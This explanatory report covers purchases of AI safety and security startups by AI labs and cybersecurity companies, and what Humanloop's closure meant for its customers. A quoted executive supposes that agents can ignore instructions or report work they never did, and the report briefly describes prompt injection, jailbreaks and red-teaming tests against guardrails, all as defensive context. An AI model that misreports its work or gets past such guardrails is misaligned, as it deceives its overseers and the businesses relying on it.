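# What happens to AI safety and security startups when AI labs or cybersecurity companies buy them

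## What do these startups sell, and what changes when one is sold?

AI safety and security startups are young companies that sell software for testing, monitoring and protecting AI systems. A typical customer builds a product on a model that somebody else trained, and needs to know whether the product works and whether a stranger could abuse it. Since 2024, larger companies have bought many of these startups. Some buyers are AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others are established sellers of cybersecurity products, such as Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and CrowdStrike. The sale is an exit for the founders and investors, who stop owning the startup as an independent company. People who rely on the software have to ask whether it will stay independent of the companies whose models it tests, and whether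 it will still be available.

The technology research firm Gartner (2026) put spending on securing AI at $2.8 billion in 2026 and forecast $4.8 billion for 2027. Those totals include more than the tools described below. For example, $433 million of the 2026 figure is for software that controls how employees use AI.

### Four kinds of tool

A guardrail is software that checks what goes into and comes out of an AI model while it runs, and blocks what breaks a rule. Dropbox, the file-storage company, chose a guardrail called Lakera Guard for the features that let people search, summarise and ask questions about their files. *How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs*, by Dropbox engineers McMillin, Wood and colleagues (2024), describes how these features handle a request. The user's text goes first to Lakera Guard, which returns confidence scores for prompt injection, where instructions planted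 in the text take control of the model's output, and for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety rules. Each Dropbox service uses the scores to determine what to do with the text. Text that passes goes to the model, and the model's answer is checked for harassing or explicit content before the user sees it.

Dropbox's engineers used red teaming to find out which guardrail worked best. Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before others do. The engineers ran Garak, a free program that tries known attacks on language models, against each guardrail. They also tested the models without a guardrail, because models resist some attacks on their own. If a guardrail blocked 90% of malicious prompts but the model alone resisted 85%, they credited the guardrail with an improvement of only 5 percentage points. Startups sell more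 elaborate versions of these tests. Dreadnode, one of two startups that CrowdStrike agreed to buy in November 2026, runs more than 100 attack methods against models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software) and ranks the weaknesses by severity, as Otto (2026) reported in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing*.

AI products can also fail when nobody is attacking them. Evaluation tools check for these failures by running a set of test cases against an AI system and scoring the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of Descript, whose agent edits videos on a user's instructions. Descript scores the agent on whether it does what the user asked, does it well and leaves the rest of the video intact. People did the scoring at first. A language model now does most of it, using criteria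 from the product team, and people periodically check that its scores agree with theirs. Descript keeps one set of tests for measuring quality and another for catching regressions, which are things the agent used to get right and no longer does. Repeating tests matters because the same model can answer the same request differently each time. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

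Tests before release miss problems the testers did not think of. Observability means recording and analysing what an AI system does in use, so that people can trace faults. Startups often sell it together with evaluation. Fiddler, the other startup in the CrowdStrike deals, traces an agent's decisions, flags changes in its behaviour over time and keeps records for auditors.

The last kind of tool checks the model file itself. Developers often download models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish one. A common file format there, Python's pickle, can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. Hugging Face scans files for malware whenever someone uploads a change, and it also lets an outside product, Protect AI's Guardian, scan its public collections, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. By April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million versions of models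 and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025). Guardian flags any file that could run arbitrary code, whatever its author intended, so these figures don't measure the number of attacks.

The four kinds overlap. Lakera sold a red-teaming product, Lakera Red, alongside its guardrail, according to CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera*. Gartner's *AI Security Testing Reviews and Ratings* groups automated red teaming and the scanning of model files in one product category.

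The market divides fairly well by who pays. Evaluation and observability tools come mostly out of software developers' budgets, and Gartner's *Market Guide for AI Evaluation and Observability Platforms* (2026) addresses its advice to heads of software engineering. Security departments mostly pay for guardrails, red teaming and file scanners. In March Gartner (2026) described platforms that apply guardrails across a company's AI systems as a tool for chief information security officers, and predicted that more than half of enterprises would use such platforms by 2028. The division is not strict. At Dropbox the security engineers ran the selection, but they agreed the longest tolerable delay with the product teams. A survey by the vendor Acuvity, which Security Magazine reported, found chief information officers leading AI security at 29% of firms and chief information security officers at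 only 14.5%, though the people who lead the work may not be the ones who pay for the software. The split has some bearing on which companies buy these startups, since security companies already have security departments as customers and AI labs already have developers.

### Three forms of deal

News reports say one company "acquired" another however the deal is structured. The structure matters to customers because it determines which company now owes them a working product.

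When a buyer purchases the whole company, it acquires the shares, and the startup usually continues as a subsidiary with everything it had before. Carta, which makes software for managing company shares, compares this in *Asset sale vs. stock sale* to buying a house with its contents. The buyer also takes on the startup's liabilities, including undiscovered ones. Customer contracts normally continue. Many of them forbid either side to transfer the contract to a third party without consent, but Katz's *Guide to Understanding Anti-Assignment Clauses* explains that a share purchase doesn't transfer the contract, because the company that signed it still exists under a new owner. A customer who wants a say needs a separate clause covering a change of control.

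Mergers are less predictable. In one common form, the buyer sets up a subsidiary that merges into the startup, and the startup survives as a legal entity. A Delaware court held in 2013 that this kind of merger did not violate a ban on transferring contracts, but a federal court in California had reached the opposite conclusion in 1991, relying on intellectual property law. Even when the contract clearly survives, it protects the customer only until it expires and only on its existing conditions, and the form of the deal does not oblige the new owner to renew it.

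Carta compares a purchase of assets to an estate sale, because the buyer chooses what to take. It might take the code and the brand, but buyers typically refuse liabilities such as debts. Each contract has to be transferred separately, and if a contract bans transfer, the customer must consent. The startup often pays off its debts and dissolves. So one company can own the software a customer uses while another, which may be about to dissolve, is still obliged to support it.

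The third form is the acqui-hire, a term that sources define differently. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, reserves it for deals in which the buyer takes over the entire company but mainly wants its engineers. The National Law Review describes acqui-hires as most often purchases of selected assets. In a narrower sense, the one that matters for AI tools, the buyer hires a startup's people without buying the company, its code or its contracts. Humanloop is an example of this narrower sense. Its founders and several engineers joined Anthropic in 2025, but the deal did not include its assets or intellectual property, as Bowden (2025) reported in *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*.

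Hutchinson writes about a similar kind of deal, in which the buyer hires the key people and pays to license the technology, again without buying the company. Microsoft's 2024 deal with the AI developer Inflection cost about $650 million, of which $620 million was for the licence and $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the mass hiring. Hutchinson says companies structure deals this way because it is fast and avoids the antitrust notification that US law requires for large acquisitions. The licence fee also gives investors some money, which makes them less likely to sue the founders who left. The antitrust motive explains deals as large as Inflection's better than small ones, which can fall below the notification threshold whatever their structure.

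Customers play little part in these deals. Their contracts stay with a company that has just lost the people who built the product, and that company may decide to shut down.

| | Purchase of the whole company | Purchase of assets | Acqui-hire (narrow sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Stay with the startup, now the buyer's subsidiary | Those the buyer wants sign new employment agreements | Those the buyer wants sign new employment agreements |
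| Code | All of it | Whatever the agreement lists | None, though some buyers pay for a licence |
| Customer contracts | Continue, unless a change-of-control clause applies | Those on the list, often only with the customer's consent | None |
| Customer data | Stays in the startup, which the buyer controls | Whatever the agreement lists | None |
| Duties to customers | All, known and unknown | Only those the buyer accepts | None; they stay with the startup while it exists |

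These tools also collect sensitive data. An evaluation or observability service may hold a customer's prompts, its users' questions, the model's answers and a record of where the product fails. In the United States, the FTC, the federal consumer-protection and competition agency, told Facebook and WhatsApp in 2014 that promises made to users about their data still apply after an acquisition. Under its later guidance, quoted in IAPP's *Keeping promises*, a buyer must either keep those promises or get permission from the people to whom the seller made them. But that rule concerns consumers, and a business that uses an evaluation tool has to rely mainly on its contract and on where the software runs. Dropbox had insisted that Lakera Guard run on Dropbox's own servers and send nothing outside its network, so a sale of Lakera would expose few of Dropbox users' prompts to anyone else.

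### Six checks

Questions about "independence" and "availability" are too broad to settle by argument, but each term can be split into three things that an outsider can at least partly look up.

A tool's independence depends first on who owns and controls it. Even before a sale, some owners may have other interests in the tool. Dropbox, for example, was a Lakera customer that liked Lakera Guard enough to invest in the company. A sale can give a single owner the power to set prices, choose what the engineers work on and close the product. If that owner is an AI lab, the tool's makers work for a company whose models the tool tests.

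The next check is whether the tool is model-neutral, meaning it works equally well with models from competing AI labs. Dropbox used the same guardrail for prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to LLaMA 3, an openly available model that it ran itself. Gartner's *AI Evaluation and Observability Platforms Reviews and Ratings* lists support for many labs' models as a mandatory feature because it keeps customers from getting locked in to one supplier. A vendor's own claim of neutrality is weak evidence. Better evidence is which models the current version supports, how soon it adds a rival lab's new model, and whether any features work only with the owner's models.

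A sale may also affect whether a startup's staff can publish unwelcome findings. In 2024, when it was still independent, Protect AI compared its free scanner with Hugging Face's own checks on more than 400,000 model files, and warned that the existing checks could give users "a false sense of security". The finding was useful to the public and also good advertising for Protect AI. Any startup can publish such criticism of a company that does not own it, but after a sale its staff may not be free to criticise their new employer. Published criticism of the new owner is good evidence that they are, but a lack of it is harder to interpret, because there may have been nothing to report and confidentiality terms are rarely public. These considerations are not a formal standard for third-party evaluators, the organisations outside an AI lab that assess its models or safety practices.

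The first question about availability is whether the tool is still a standalone product, which customers can buy and use without the acquirer's wider platform. Fiddler's software will become Falcon Observe, part of CrowdStrike's Falcon platform. Whatever its name, it will still be a standalone product if companies that use no other CrowdStrike product can buy it.

Another check is whether the code is both open source and still maintained. An open-source licence lets people keep using their copies and start a fork, a separate version of the project developed from a copy of its code. But security software goes out of date quickly. In the six months to April 2025, Protect AI updated its commercial scanner using more than 200 outside reports of weaknesses in model files. A scanner that went six months without such updates would let through files that a current one catches.

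Finally, the shutdown notice is the time between telling customers that a product will close and closing it. How much notice customers need depends on the tool. Anthropic advises developers to pick an evaluation framework quickly and put their effort into the test cases, which suggests that a customer who can export its test cases may manage with fairly short notice. Replacing a guardrail takes longer. Dropbox made a shortlist, tested every candidate with attacks, measured the delays, and then connected the one it chose to a single product before extending it to others. A customer whose guardrail closes has to repeat much of that work while its own product is running.

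## Who has bought whom since 2024, at what price, and why?

AI companies account for a small share of cybersecurity acquisitions. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, tracked 426 mergers and acquisitions in 2025. Thirteen involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024, according to Kovacs in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. SecurityWeek had listed more than 240 deals in 2026 by mid-August, Kovacs reported in *Fortinet Acquires AI Security Company Virtue AI*. That is about 32 a month, slightly fewer than in 2025.

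AI's share of deals nevertheless seems to have grown. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* counted 42 deals in February 2026, and Momentum Cyber's *April Normalizes After Record Q1* lists four purchases of AI security companies that month. Palo Alto Networks bought Koi for $400 million, Varonis bought AllTrue.ai for $126 million, Check Point bought Cyata and Proofpoint bought Acuvity. Those four purchases make up roughly one deal in ten, well above the 3% of 2025, though SecurityWeek and Momentum Cyber may define an AI company differently. Momentum Cyber called the month an "inflection point", but it makes money by advising on such sales. In October, SecurityWeek counted 37 deals and named two AI developers, Anthropic and Cohere, among the significant buyers (Kovacs, 2026, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*).

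Some of the buyers are being bought too. Varonis bought AllTrue.ai in February, and Otto reported that by November Proofpoint had agreed to buy Varonis for $6.3 billion, so AllTrue.ai is due to change owners again.

### The deals

The table lists the main purchases of startups that test, monitor or protect AI systems, by date of announcement. "Reported" prices come from the press. A dash means no figure is given.

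| Announced | Startup | Buyer | What the startup made | Money raised | Price | Form of deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Red teaming and guardrails | $44 million | Undisclosed | Whole company |
| April 2025 | Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Model-file scanning, red teaming and guardrails | $108.5 million | $650–700 million, reported | Whole company |
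| May 2025 | Apex | Tenable | Controls on how staff use AI | $7 million | $105 million, reported | Whole company |
| June 2025 | Invariant Labs | Snyk | Guardrails and security tests for agents | – | Undisclosed | Whole company |
| August 2025 | Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Guardrails and controls on how staff use AI | $23 million | About $250 million, reported | Whole company |
| August 2025 | Humanloop | Anthropic | Evaluation tools | $7.91 million | Undisclosed | Acqui-hire |
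| September 2025 | Aim | Cato Networks | Guardrails and controls on how staff use AI | $28 million | $300–350 million, reported | Whole company |
| September 2025 | CalypsoAI | F5 | Guardrails and red teaming | – | $180 million, reported | Whole company |
| September 2025 | Lakera | Check Point | Guardrails and red teaming | $30 million | $300 million, press estimate | Whole company |
| September 2025 | Pangea | CrowdStrike | Guardrails | – | $260 million, reported | Whole company |
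| November 2025 | SPLX | Zscaler | Red teaming | – | Undisclosed | Whole company |
| March 2026 | Promptfoo | OpenAI | Evaluation tools and red teaming | Over $23 million | Undisclosed | Whole company |
| June 2026 | Virtue AI | Meta | Red teaming and guardrails | $30 million | Undisclosed | Acqui-hire of three founders and other staff |
| August 2026 | Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | Security testing, guardrails and compliance checks | – | Undisclosed | Whole company |
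| August 2026 | Virtue AI | Fortinet | Red teaming and guardrails | $30 million | Undisclosed; "immaterial" to Fortinet | Whole company, after the Meta hires |
| October 2026 | Opaque Systems | Anthropic | Hardware protection for data that AI systems use | $55.5 million | Undisclosed | Team and technology; startup winding down |
| November 2026 | Fiddler AI | CrowdStrike | Observability, evaluation and guardrails | – | $400 million, reported | Whole company, agreed |
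| November 2026 | Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | Red teaming | – | $95 million, reported | Whole company, agreed |

### How far to trust the prices

The $300 million price for Lakera is the best-known figure in the table and among the least certain. Check Point didn't disclose a price. CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* gives the figure in its headline but calls it an estimate in the text.

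CrowdStrike didn't disclose what it would pay for Fiddler and Dreadnode either. The figures come from the Wall Street Journal, and Otto adds that CrowdStrike expects to pay mostly in cash and partly in shares, handed over in stages as conditions are met. Staged payments are one reason a headline price can differ from the price in the buyer's accounts. If founders receive their shares only by staying in their jobs, US accounting rules treat those shares as pay for future work, so the buyer leaves them out of the purchase price, though a newspaper's source may well include them. Both deals are due to close in the CrowdStrike fiscal quarter ending in January 2027.

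Some buyers disclose the price. Akamai, which sells cloud computing and security, announced in May 2026 that it would pay about $205 million for LayerX, whose software controls what employees do with AI tools in their web browsers (Palmer, 2026, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*). Fortinet, a large maker of firewalls, said only that its payment for Virtue AI was immaterial to its business. Fortinet takes in billions of dollars a year, so the payment could be a few million dollars or many tens of millions.

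Where the table has both a price and the money raised, the buyer paid between six and fifteen times what investors had put in. Such returns help explain why so many founders sold within a few years of starting. The sample is biased toward high returns, though, because people who sold well have more reason to disclose the price. A high valuation doesn't guarantee that a startup will last. Investors valued Opaque Systems at about $300 million when it raised $24 million in February 2026 (Intel Capital, *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation to Advance Confidential AI*), but eight months later it was winding down. Promptfoo's last known valuation, $86 million in July 2025, is a poor guide to what OpenAI paid the following year. Startups could also raise money without selling, as HiddenLayer, another AI security startup, did when it raised $100 million in September 2026 (Arghire 2026,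 *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*).

### What the AI labs wanted

The AI labs in the table mostly bought developer tools, and the people who make them, to build their own platforms for agents. The security companies mostly bought products that fill a gap in what they already sold to security departments. The buyers' own statements support this explanation, but companies always give a good reason for a purchase in their press releases. What a buyer acquired and what it already sold are better evidence.

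Anthropic's acqui-hire of Humanloop fits the explanation closely. Anthropic took the three founders and about a dozen engineers and researchers, but not the intellectual property. Brad Abrams, who led product work on Anthropic's API, praised the team's "proven experience in AI tooling and evaluation" in a TechCrunch story reposted in aggregoctt's *Anthropic nabs Humanloop team as competition for enterprise AI talent heats up*. TechCrunch called the missing intellectual property a "moot point", because in this industry the valuable knowledge is in people's heads. That is plausible for Anthropic, which could have the same engineers build something similar, but it doesn't help a customer who needs the original product to keep running.

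Two other purchases by Anthropic followed the same course, although neither startup worked on safety. Vercept, in Seattle, built agents that operate a user's computer. Anthropic took its technology and some of its employees, and Vercept told users that its desktop application would close in 30 days, according to GeekWire's *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit*. Mendral made an agent that diagnoses failures in developers' automated software tests. In *The Mendral team is joining Anthropic*, its founders, Alba and Luzzardi, wrote that they would continue the work at Anthropic and wind down their customer product.

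Anthropic's deal with Opaque Systems is harder to classify because reports of it differ. Opaque's product uses confidential computing, in which a processor protects data even while a program works on them, so an AI system can use sensitive records without exposing them to whoever runs the machine. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, calls the deal an acquisition. A Japanese article by 三村 (2026), *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*, describes Anthropic taking in the team while the company moves to close and its open-source work continues. That looks more like hiring the team and buying the technology than buying the whole company.

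Anthropic's purpose in buying Opaque is to make the work that agents carry out more secure, according to LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026). The deal therefore does serve an agent platform, but with security technology rather than developer tools. Anthropic also knew the product already, since SiliconANGLE (2026) listed it in May as an Opaque customer, along with the software company ServiceNow and the consulting firm Accenture. A lab that buys its supplier can keep using the technology, but the supplier's other customers may not be able to.

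Meta, which trains its own general models, gave a different kind of reason for hiring from Virtue AI in June 2026. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) quotes an internal memo about keeping Meta's own products and agents "safe, reliable, and trustworthy". The memo did not mention a platform for other companies. Axios also connected the hiring to politics, reporting that Anthropic had recently pulled back its latest models and that the labs were paying more attention to the security of agents as the White House scrutinised which models to withdraw. On that account, a lab might want security researchers even if it had no plans to sell their tools.

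The first half of the explanation should therefore be broader, saying that labs buy what helps them build *or protect* their own products. The explanation is more useful for describing what labs take from the startups. In every lab deal described so far, the startup's people moved to the lab, and the lab did not commit to keep selling the startup's product to its existing customers.

### What the security companies wanted

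Security companies more often say they are buying to complete their product range. CTech reported that Check Point looked at more than 20 AI security startups before choosing Lakera. Check Point said the purchase would let it offer "a full end-to-end AI security stack", and its chief executive, Nadav Zafrir, praised the product's precision and speed. Check Point also valued Lakera's staff of about 70, since it planned to turn the startup's Zurich office into its global research centre for AI security. Lakera had also collected more than 80 million records of attacks through Gandalf, its red-teaming game and research tool, and a competitor would have trouble reproducing those quickly.

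Fortinet had launched FortiAIGate earlier in 2026 to protect language models from prompt injection and data leaks. According to Fortinet's announcement, which Pipeline carried as *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI for Continuous AI Protection*, Virtue AI would let customers attack their own agents in more than 50 simulated environments, find AI applications that employees had installed without permission, and repeat the tests each time a model changed. The testing was a larger addition than Virtue AI's guardrails, which overlap with what FortiAIGate already did.

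Akamai gave nearly the same explanation for buying LayerX. Palmer reports that Mani Sundaram, who runs Akamai's security business, said customers' existing controls did not show how employees used AI tools, and that LayerX "helps close that gap". Palmer found the same theme across the first half of 2026, when several security companies bought expertise on AI agents.

The gap also keeps changing, which would explain why some buyers soon made more acquisitions. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, then Koi, whose product secures agents on employees' computers. Check Point bought Lakera, then Cyata, which finds the agents running inside a company and controls what they may do. CrowdStrike bought Pangea in 2025, then Fiddler and Dreadnode. The purchases shifted from mainly guardrails and controls on chatbot use in 2025 to mostly agent-related products in 2026.

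However, filling gaps does not fully explain the timing. Four of the purchases in the table, by Cato Networks, F5, Check Point and CrowdStrike, came in September 2025, and CTech already described Check Point as joining a wave. The four companies are unlikely to have all discovered the same gap independently that month. Each had reason to fear that customers would move to a competitor with a more complete range, and that the best startups would be gone if it waited. Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, expects the process to continue, with several categories of AI security product ending up inside bigger platforms, as Zorz (2026) reported in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*.

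### One startup, two buyers

An AI lab and a security company each took a part of Virtue AI within about two months, which makes it close to a natural experiment. In June, Meta hired the co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, along with other members of the team. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to the head of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab. In August, the security company Fortinet bought Virtue AI. Cooley (2026), the law firm that represented Virtue AI both times, calls the Meta deal an "acqui-hire" and the Fortinet one an acquisition.

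Each buyer took what the explanation predicts. Meta put the researchers to work on its own systems and did not take the business, which sold red teaming and guardrails to other companies. Fortinet wanted that business even without the three founders, and its chief executive, Ken Xie, talked about what "Virtue AI's technology" would do for customers. Meta may also have wanted the product but failed to agree on a price, and the founders' departure may have left Virtue AI with little choice but to sell. Still, this case separates hiring the people from buying the product more clearly than any other in the table.

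For customers, the sale of a whole company can still mean losing the people who led its research. Fortinet acquired the code and the company that held the contracts, but the research leaders were already working for Meta.

### Promptfoo and Fiddler

OpenAI bought Promptfoo, whose developer tool attacks AI systems to find security weaknesses. Developers ran its tests as part of their ordinary work, often with its free command-line program, so its sale to an AI lab rather than a security company is less surprising than it first seems.

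OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses to create and run what it calls AI coworkers. Kovacs reported that Frontier would gain automated red teaming, security checks during development, and records that let people trace what an agent had done. Srinivas Narayanan, OpenAI's technology chief for business applications, emphasised the startup's "deep engineering expertise". The Promptfoo deal differs from the other lab deals because OpenAI bought the entire company and promised to keep improving its open-source project.

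Fiddler is the more serious misfit because it is an observability tool for people who build agents as well as a security product. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a platform on which developers test agents before launch, compare combinations of models and settings, and find the step at which an agent's reasoning went wrong. It also describes Centor, a set of Fiddler models that filter malicious prompts and block harmful output, adding less than 80 milliseconds to each request. Security companies do buy guardrails like Centor, but CrowdStrike could have bought one without the developer tools, and had already done so with Pangea.

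Most of these startups sold several kinds of tool, so the explanation can be made to fit almost any purchase by calling the startup a developer-tool company or a security company, depending on who bought it. A better test is what each buyer does afterwards: whose budget it asks to pay for the product, and what it combines the product with. CrowdStrike is adding Fiddler, a tool that developers used, to Falcon, which it sells to security departments, and is betting that those departments will pay for it. It also plans to use Dreadnode's findings to recommend security improvements in another of its products, Falcon Guardian.

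George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's founder and chief executive, explained that bet when the deals were announced. He wrote that security had for decades meant keeping attackers out, and he called safety "the bigger opportunity", by which he meant letting AI work at full speed inside a business while a person stays in control. His reasoning is that an agent with a valid password and permission to use its tools can still make a bad decision, ignore its instructions or report work it never did. Ordinary security software misses these failures because it looks for intruders. A company using agents therefore needs a way to stop them and a record of what they did, which is why Kurtz calls Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent".

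Kurtz also claims that the surer a company is that it can stop any agent, the more agents it will use. If that is right, a business's spending on safety depends on how much AI it uses as well as how many people are attacking it, and each control sold allows businesses to use more agents that need controlling. Kurtz was introducing such a control at the time, a switch that shuts down agents from outside the model.

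The argument about failures without an attacker is sound and does not depend on CrowdStrike's products. Kurtz's claim about the size of the market has less support. Gartner's forecast for products that secure AI systems and agents, quoted in Fortinet's announcement, is $16.4 billion in 2030, while companies already spend well over $200 billion a year on information security of all kinds. Gartner's category is narrower than what Kurtz calls safety, so the forecast does not refute him, but he offered no larger figure. He also uses "safety" more narrowly than a safety researcher would. He means a business's control over its own agents, and largely leaves out whether the underlying model is dangerous to anyone else.

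### A buyer of neither kind

Anaconda fits neither half of the explanation. It distributes the open-source Python packages that many data scientists and AI developers rely on, and is neither an AI lab nor a security company. In August 2026 it bought Enkrypt AI, which tests models and agents and turns regulations such as the EU AI Act into rules that software can enforce. Enkrypt AI also checks MCP servers, the programs through which agents reach outside tools and data. According to Anaconda (2026), Enkrypt AI scanned 25,000 of these servers in two months and found vulnerabilities in 73%.

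Anaconda's reasons combine the two motives. It had recently bought Kilo Code, for software engineering with agents, and wanted one platform where developers could both build and secure AI systems, similar to OpenAI's plan for Frontier. But Anaconda's chief executive, David DeSanto, justified the later purchase by saying that these developers need approval from the board, the lawyers and the chief information security officer, which is closer to a security company's argument.

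A buyer's existing customers are a better guide to its motives than whether it is a lab or a security company. OpenAI and Anaconda both serve developers, and both bought testing tools to offer them. Unlike OpenAI, Anaconda has no frontier model of its own to favour, and it describes Enkrypt AI as vendor-neutral. Enkrypt AI was already a compliance partner of OpenAI when Anaconda bought it, and similar support for Anthropic's customers was coming.

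## What happened to Humanloop's customers when its team joined Anthropic?

In July 2025, the London startup Humanloop told its customers that its evaluation platform would close, and 53 days later they lost access to it and everything they had stored there. Anthropic hired the people who built the platform but did not buy the software, so customers had to switch to another company's tool or build their own.

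### What customers kept in Humanloop

Companies used Humanloop to write prompts, the instructions an application sends to a model, and to test whether a new prompt or model made the application better or worse. They could keep every version of a prompt, compare the outputs of different models, and score the results with human reviewers, code or a language model, according to AI Engineer's *Real ROI*. The platform also logged what applications did in use, and in December 2024 Humanloop reported processing millions of logs a day from thousands of AI products.

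The first version focused on those logs. Raza Habib, Humanloop's chief executive, told MLOps Community that larger customers then wanted to be confident an application worked before they released it even to a test group. These companies therefore began using Humanloop to help decide what to release.

Gusto, which sells payroll and personnel software, went furthest in this direction. Humanloop published an account of how Gusto tested its AI assistant, Gus. Whenever an engineer proposed a change to a prompt or model, Humanloop ran the new version on a stored set of real customer questions and posted an accuracy score beside the proposed code. If the score was too low, Gusto's system blocked the release. Customer support staff read Gus's conversations and added the instructive ones to the set.

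According to the same account, this work raised the share of customer enquiries that AI resolved from 10% to 30%. Its headline describes this as a threefold improvement in accuracy, but an assistant can also resolve more enquiries by handling more kinds of request. The account is marketing material, so it is better evidence of how Gusto worked than of how much Gusto gained.

Humanloop's customers included Duolingo, whose linguists shaped prompts for its language lessons, according to AI Engineer's *Raza Habib*, and Vanta, which sells compliance software. Filevine, which makes case-management software for law firms, called Humanloop its "system of record" for prompts. Its legal experts judged the model's outputs and left comments in Humanloop. Product managers and engineers could then change the prompts in the live product without redeploying the application. According to Humanloop's account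 of Filevine, this cut each round of changes from three days to five minutes. An application that gets its prompts this way may depend on the supplier whenever someone uses it, not only when engineers run tests.

Filevine used models from both Google and Anthropic, and it wanted Humanloop partly so that it could try new models without starting its evaluations from scratch. Before Humanloop, it had managed the work in spreadsheets.

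### The 53 days

On 17 July 2025, Humanloop told all its users by email that it had "entered into a process to be acquired" and would switch off its website and API on 8 September. The email did not name the buyer. A customer posted the full text on the forum Hacker News (BillinghamJ, in *Tell HN*).

Billing stopped on 30 July, so customers could use the service free for its last 40 days. On 13 August, Anthropic confirmed the hires and Humanloop (2025) announced the closure in its changelog. Humanloop promised to contact customers whose yearly subscriptions ran past September about partial refunds. Anyone who had missed the July email had 26 days left before the closure.

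Humanloop wrote in its migration guide that it had tried to give as much notice as possible "whilst working through legal constraints". It did not explain the constraints, but companies negotiating a sale usually have to keep it confidential. Because of the secrecy, customers spent the first 27 days choosing a replacement without knowing where the team was going, and could not judge whether the buyer might offer a successor worth waiting for.

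Humanloop's customers had plenty of alternatives. In the Hacker News thread alone, people from four competing companies (Agenta, LangWatch, PromptLayer and Orq.ai) offered to help them move.

Whether 53 days was enough depended on how much a customer had built. Anthropic advises teams starting out that 20 to 50 simple test cases are plenty, and a team could move that many quickly. Gusto, by contrast, had more than 100 employees working in Humanloop and relied on it to block releases automatically. City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry* also lists financial firms and healthcare providers among Humanloop's customers. Such companies often have to review a new supplier's security before they send it any records, and that review can take much of the 53 days.

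### What customers could take with them

Humanloop wrote a free program that downloaded a customer's data through the existing API. It saved test cases, prompts with their full version history, and the settings and summary statistics for each evaluation, all in common text formats.

The program left out the logs unless the customer changed a setting. Humanloop explained this in the instructions, but a customer who ran the program with its default settings would have downloaded no record of what its application had done in use. The judgments on individual answers were stored with the logs, so they would have been missing too, leaving only the summary statistics. Customers with more than a million logs could not use the program to download them and had to ask Humanloop for a custom export. The platform took in millions of logs a day, so its largest customers must have easily passed that limit.

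These omissions mattered because the deletion was final. Humanloop said in the July email that it would delete customer data from both its servers and its backups soon after closing.

Other things could be copied but not reused directly. PromptLayer, a competitor, told Humanloop's customers that they could upload their test cases but would have to rebuild their evaluators, the components that score answers. It advised running a baseline evaluation afterwards, which is good advice because a rebuilt evaluator may score the same answer differently. If Gusto's assistant had scored 90% in Humanloop and 85% in a new tool, the new evaluator could have caused the difference even if the assistant had not changed. A team needed a new baseline before it could tell whether its product was getting worse.

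Customers also had to replace whatever they had connected to Humanloop. For Gusto, that would include the check on each code change, the block on releases, and a daily report with links to the conversations that needed attention. Humanloop's export program came with an import program, but it could only load the data back into Humanloop.

Filevine, probably unlike most customers, had taken the precaution of running the whole Humanloop application in a private section of Amazon's cloud and holding the encryption keys itself. This setup kept its clients' legal records isolated from other customers' data, but it would not have provided updates or technical support once Humanloop's engineers had left.

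### An acquisition that Anthropic says it did not make

Humanloop and Anthropic described the deal differently. In both its changelog and its migration guide, Humanloop explained its closure with the words "Following our acquisition". Y Combinator, an investor in the startup, lists the company as "Acquired" on its page *Humanloop*. Anthropic told journalists that it had bought neither the company nor its intellectual property. Sifted's *Anthropic hires cofounders of AI startup HumanLoop* (2025) confirmed this and reported that Anthropic hired around ten people. Y Combinator lists a team of 14, so few people can have been left.

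The two descriptions may differ because the July email referred only to a process, and talks that began about buying the company could have ended in a set of job offers. Startups also tend to prefer the word "acquisition" because it sounds like a success. Anthropic's description of what it bought is more reliable, because a buyer knows what it paid for and Anthropic had no obvious reason to understate it.

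Because Anthropic bought none of Humanloop's assets, customers still had to take any claim for a refund or support to Humanloop, and there was no new owner they could ask to keep the platform open. Their data had some protection, since the deal gave Anthropic no right to the prompts, logs and test results they had stored. Some of those records showed how well rival labs' models performed.

Critics worried more about the investors. In objections to the deal that BusinessCloud collected, Edmund Humenberger, who runs Synbiotic EDA, wrote that investors in AI startups "now own an empty shell". Jonathan Conway, chief technology officer of Kanexa, expected such deals to make it harder for founders to raise money. If a lab can hire a startup's key staff, an investor's shares may be worth little even when the startup has built something valuable, and the next investor will take that into account.

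The founders wrote that Humanloop's mission had always been the safe and rapid adoption of AI, and that Anthropic was the "ideal home to amplify our impact". Habib thanked customers and investors for getting the company to that point.

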